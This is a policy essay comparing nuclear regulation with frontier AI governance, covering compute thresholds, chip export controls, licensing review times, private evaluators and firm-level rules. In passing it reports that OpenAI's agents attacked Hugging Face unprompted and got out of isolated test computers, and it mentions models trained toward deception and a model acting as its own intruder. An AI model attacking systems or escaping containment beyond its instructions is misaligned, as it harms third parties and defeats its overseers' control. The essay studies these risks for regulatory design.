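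A ban on harmful uses also works poorly when no user has done anything wrong. Hacking was already illegal when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but nobody had told them to do it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that users generally cannot detect whether training has given a model a tendency to deceive.

Rules on use can also burden far more people. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a 2025 Texas bill on AI that affects decisions about jobs, loans and other services. Under the bill, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm would choose who saw the ad. AI's general uses are a good reason to exempt such employers, but a much weaker reason to exempt the developer.

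### Weights can be copied

Model weights are far easier to copy than plutonium is to make, so controls on weights may fail. AI Frontiers describes the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if outsiders can't get the material elsewhere. War on the Rocks points out that nuclear-armed states keep their weapons in guarded places, while AI companies make money by distributing their products as widely as possible.

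Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, replies that governments can control the chips used for training. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each dual-use good listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which governments coordinate their nuclear export rules, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. The companies that matter most for chips are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country that stockpiled or smuggled them would soon need more.

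This argument is convincing for training. But chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, because they make the dangerous product and are not part of it. Someone who stole a few centrifuges would still have to enrich the uranium, which could take years, while a thief with a model's weights would need only enough chips to run it, a small fraction of the number that trained it.

Horowitz and Kahn also point to reports of large-scale chip smuggling into China, and expect Chinese companies to catch up with current suppliers eventually. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less attractive if developers learned to train models with less computing power or across many sites.

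The nuclear controls were imperfect too. A September 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval Politika reprinted in Russian, argues that people who cite them as a model exaggerate their success. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs because of the cost. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan built bombs anyway.

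Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, though President Kennedy predicted in 1963 that 15 to 25 would have them within a decade. Controls on chips could likewise be worth having if they gave governments a few more years to prepare. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can delay the spread of a technology, but not that they can prevent it.

### Nothing to weigh

The NRC can define its strictest category with a one-line formula because a gram of plutonium is equally dangerous everywhere and will be just as dangerous in ten years. AI laws mostly rely on the number of operations used in training, which is a poor and worsening guide to danger.

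Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It beat many larger models at mathematics and programming. Models of this type do better with more time to work on a question, and a count of training operations does not include that time. Dozens of small models working together may also be more dangerous than one large model, even though each is below the threshold.

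Developers can also dispute how many operations they used. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model, but its computers crash and it has to repeat work that took another 2 × 10^25. Counting the repeated work brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold; otherwise the company is below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also reject the alternative of a rule that applies once a model has a dangerous ability, because developers would then have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities.

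Regulators have managed without a good measure of risk before. The United States licensed dozens of power reactors before a 1975 government study made the first serious attempt to calculate how likely a meltdown was. Until then, officials relied on strong containment buildings, backup systems and distance from cities. AI developers have no barrier that engineers trust as much as a containment building, and OpenAI's isolated test computers failed to contain its agents. Still, regulators can use a rough count of computing operations to decide which developers must submit to testing, and use the test results to decide what happens to the model.

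### The companies know more than the government

The American government built the first atomic bombs and kept the knowledge to itself for years, so when it began to license private reactors, it understood them at least as well as the applicants did. The *Foreign Affairs* article points out that private companies are building AI faster than governments can regulate it. According to Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Klyman and Piliero made a similar objection in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024).

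The government has never had all the expertise, though, which is why General Groves needed DuPont. An AI regulator could charge developers for its work, as the NRC does. If reviewing a frontier model took ten times as many hours as reviewing GLE's plant, the bill at the same hourly rate would be about $33 million, which is small for a company that spends billions on computers. Hiring reviewers would be harder, because most federal salaries stop at around $200,000 and frontier developers pay good researchers several times that. Congress could exempt the regulator from the ordinary pay scale, as it has done for some financial regulators.

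Knowledgeable officials could still abuse their power. Patel admits he does not know how to design a regulator that could not become a tool for a government takeover. Congress tried to reduce this danger at the NRC by giving it five members with fixed terms, no more than three from one party. But in June 2025 Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson before his term ended. If a president can do that at the NRC, an AI commission would probably be no safer. Written findings, short orders and quick review by a judge would be better protection, because they limit what even a loyal official can do to a company.

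### Licences can protect the leaders

David Sacks has called Amodei's plan "a DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for their licences. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports his predictions that models would wait in long queues for approval, that China would get ahead because it would not adopt the same limits, and that only Anthropic could easily comply with the rules. Amodei answers that his company tries to write proposals that slow the leaders and help smaller competitors, for example by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget.

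Jeremy Kahn, who writes for Fortune, sides mostly with Amodei. He notes that San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them, and that the United States won the Cold War with fairly strict rules on nuclear material. The restaurants are weak evidence, because opening one costs far less than training a frontier model, and high training costs would keep the AI industry small even without regulation.

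Thresholds protect small companies only while they stay small. A challenger that reaches the frontier has to meet the full requirements just when it most needs to move quickly, whereas the leaders already have the lawyers and the test results.

Sacks's point about queues is stronger. Anthropic released new frontier models in April, June and November 2026, so if a review took 16 months, as GLE's did, Anthropic would have replaced a model before getting permission to sell it.

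A one-month review would be much easier for developers to bear. Trump's executive order of June 2026 asked companies to let the government review powerful models 30 days before release, according to The Free Press's introduction to *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (Ferguson, 2026). Congress could make that period compulsory and let officials extend it only if they found a specific danger. Automatic approval at the deadline would be worse, because an overworked agency could then approve a dangerous model by doing nothing.

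### Approvals, private evaluators and rules on the firm

Approval regulation requires a company to satisfy an authority at fixed points before it can continue. Belfield describes how such a system could grow in steps. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs. Later they would submit a "safety case", as nuclear plant owners do, which is a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually they would need permission to start. After training, independent testers would examine the model, and the regulator could demand more tests or safeguards before release. A company that refused to take part could lose the right to accumulate advanced chips.

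In 2024 Belfield expected that only 5 to 10 companies would train frontier models, each no more than once or twice a year. That would mean at most 20 reviews a year, which a small agency could handle. Approval before training is the weaker of the two stages, because there is no model to test yet. An inspector can check a finished reactor against its blueprints, but a training plan doesn't show what the model will be able to do.

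In a regulatory market, one of the options in Amodei's essay, private organisations would do most of the testing. The government would set the standards, authorise these evaluators and inspect their work. Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield proposed a version of this in 2019. Private evaluators can pay well and hire quickly, which would help with the shortage of expertise.

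A weakness of private evaluators is that developers would prefer lenient ones. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities and could switch agencies, and the agencies gave top grades to many securities that later collapsed. The regulator could reduce this problem by charging all developers a fee and assigning the evaluators itself. Hatz reports another suggestion, to let private auditors check a company's management and security but keep the most safety-critical tests for a public body.

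Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the firm, for example any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. Such a company would have to manage risks from everything it does, including how it vets staff, guards secret methods and uses its own unreleased models. They compare this with banking, where a change in how the company behaves can make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas a drug normally does not become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

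This design solves several problems with counting operations. A budget changes more slowly than a training method, and accountants already know how to check it. The design would also cover harm that no single model causes, such as a spy's sabotage of the company's safety systems. But a company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model could stay below the $1 billion threshold, and so could anyone who stole such a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the duties should be, so their design could support anything from a yearly report to a licence.

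Rules for the firm and approval rules for its models would work well together. A developer could have permanent duties on security and staff, and also undergo a separate review for each model it wanted to release or use widely internally. Nuclear companies already work under both kinds of rule, since the NRC examines who owns a plant as well as what is in it.

### What 43 studies took from the nuclear case

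Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. They fall into four groups: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The last group is fairly new and the most optimistic. Several works in it recommend "affirmative safety", under which a developer must show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance.

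Hatz's main conclusion is that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. The comparison provides concepts for thinking about rivalry, such as the idea that two powers may hold back because each can destroy the other's project. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments seriously considered international control of atomic energy in the 1940s.

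Nuclear history also offers examples of what fails. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Toby Ord notes in one study that Soviet spies got into even the Manhattan Project, and concludes that a leading AI developer should not count on secrecy to give it time for final safety work.

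She makes a fair case, but her selection of works probably favours it. She included only works that examine a nuclear example in enough depth and draw lessons from it. People who think the comparison is useless are less likely to write such a work. Most of the 43 works also concern states and treaties, so they offer much less evidence on how to regulate a company.

### Obligations that need little change

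Nuclear rules about people and companies are the easiest to apply to AI developers, because they do not depend on a physical material. The few employees who can copy a frontier model's weights could go through the same background investigation as someone with access to weapons designs, though Congress would first have to change some employment law. A developer could also fill in the form that defence contractors already use to disclose foreign owners, lenders and customers, even if it does no classified work.

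Resident inspectors would also transfer well to AI. The NRC pays its own inspectors and has long limited how many years they can spend at one plant, so that they don't grow too close to its managers. Embedded evaluators at AI companies could work on the same terms. INPO-style peer inspection would need an antitrust exemption and a regulator's backing, but the method could stay much the same.

### Obligations that need a substitute for fissile material

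Other nuclear rules depend on having something to count or guard. AI would need a substitute for each of them, and no substitute is as good as the original.

| Nuclear rule | Possible substitute in AI | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Licence category by grams | Training operations or spending to decide who is covered, test results to decide how strictly | Efficient models may escape the threshold, and tests may miss abilities |
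| Regular count of the material | A log of every copy of the weights and of large data transfers | A thief's copy leaves the original in place |
| Export permission for centrifuges | Export permission for advanced chips | Smuggling, rented computers and stolen weights |
| Defence against a specified attack | A required RAND security level, with simulated attacks | The model itself may be the intruder |
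| Insurance priced on plant records | Insurance priced on test results and near misses | Few incidents to learn from |

The obligation in the second row is the most urgent, because a company that doesn't know how many copies of its weights exist cannot protect them. A log of the copies would cost little, and though it would not stop a theft, it could shorten the time before anyone noticed. Strict accounting for uranium came only after the losses at Apollo.

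### Obligations that do not transfer

The ban on private possession does not fit a technology that millions of people use at work. Congress could ban private companies from building some future system, but it would first have to define that system, which has proved hard in early attempts. A state monopoly would also recreate the conflict of interest that the Energy Department had at Rocky Flats.

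Classifying AI research from the moment it is created would be even less workable. In 1946 most of the people who understood bomb design worked for the American government or its close allies, but AI researchers in dozens of countries now publish thousands of papers a year. The government could still classify a few results, such as a test that reveals how to make a pathogen, without classifying the whole field.

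The shared accident fund would fail because there are too few frontier AI developers to share the cost. The NRC can take back nuclear material after it revokes a licence, but a regulator could not take back a model whose weights have been published.
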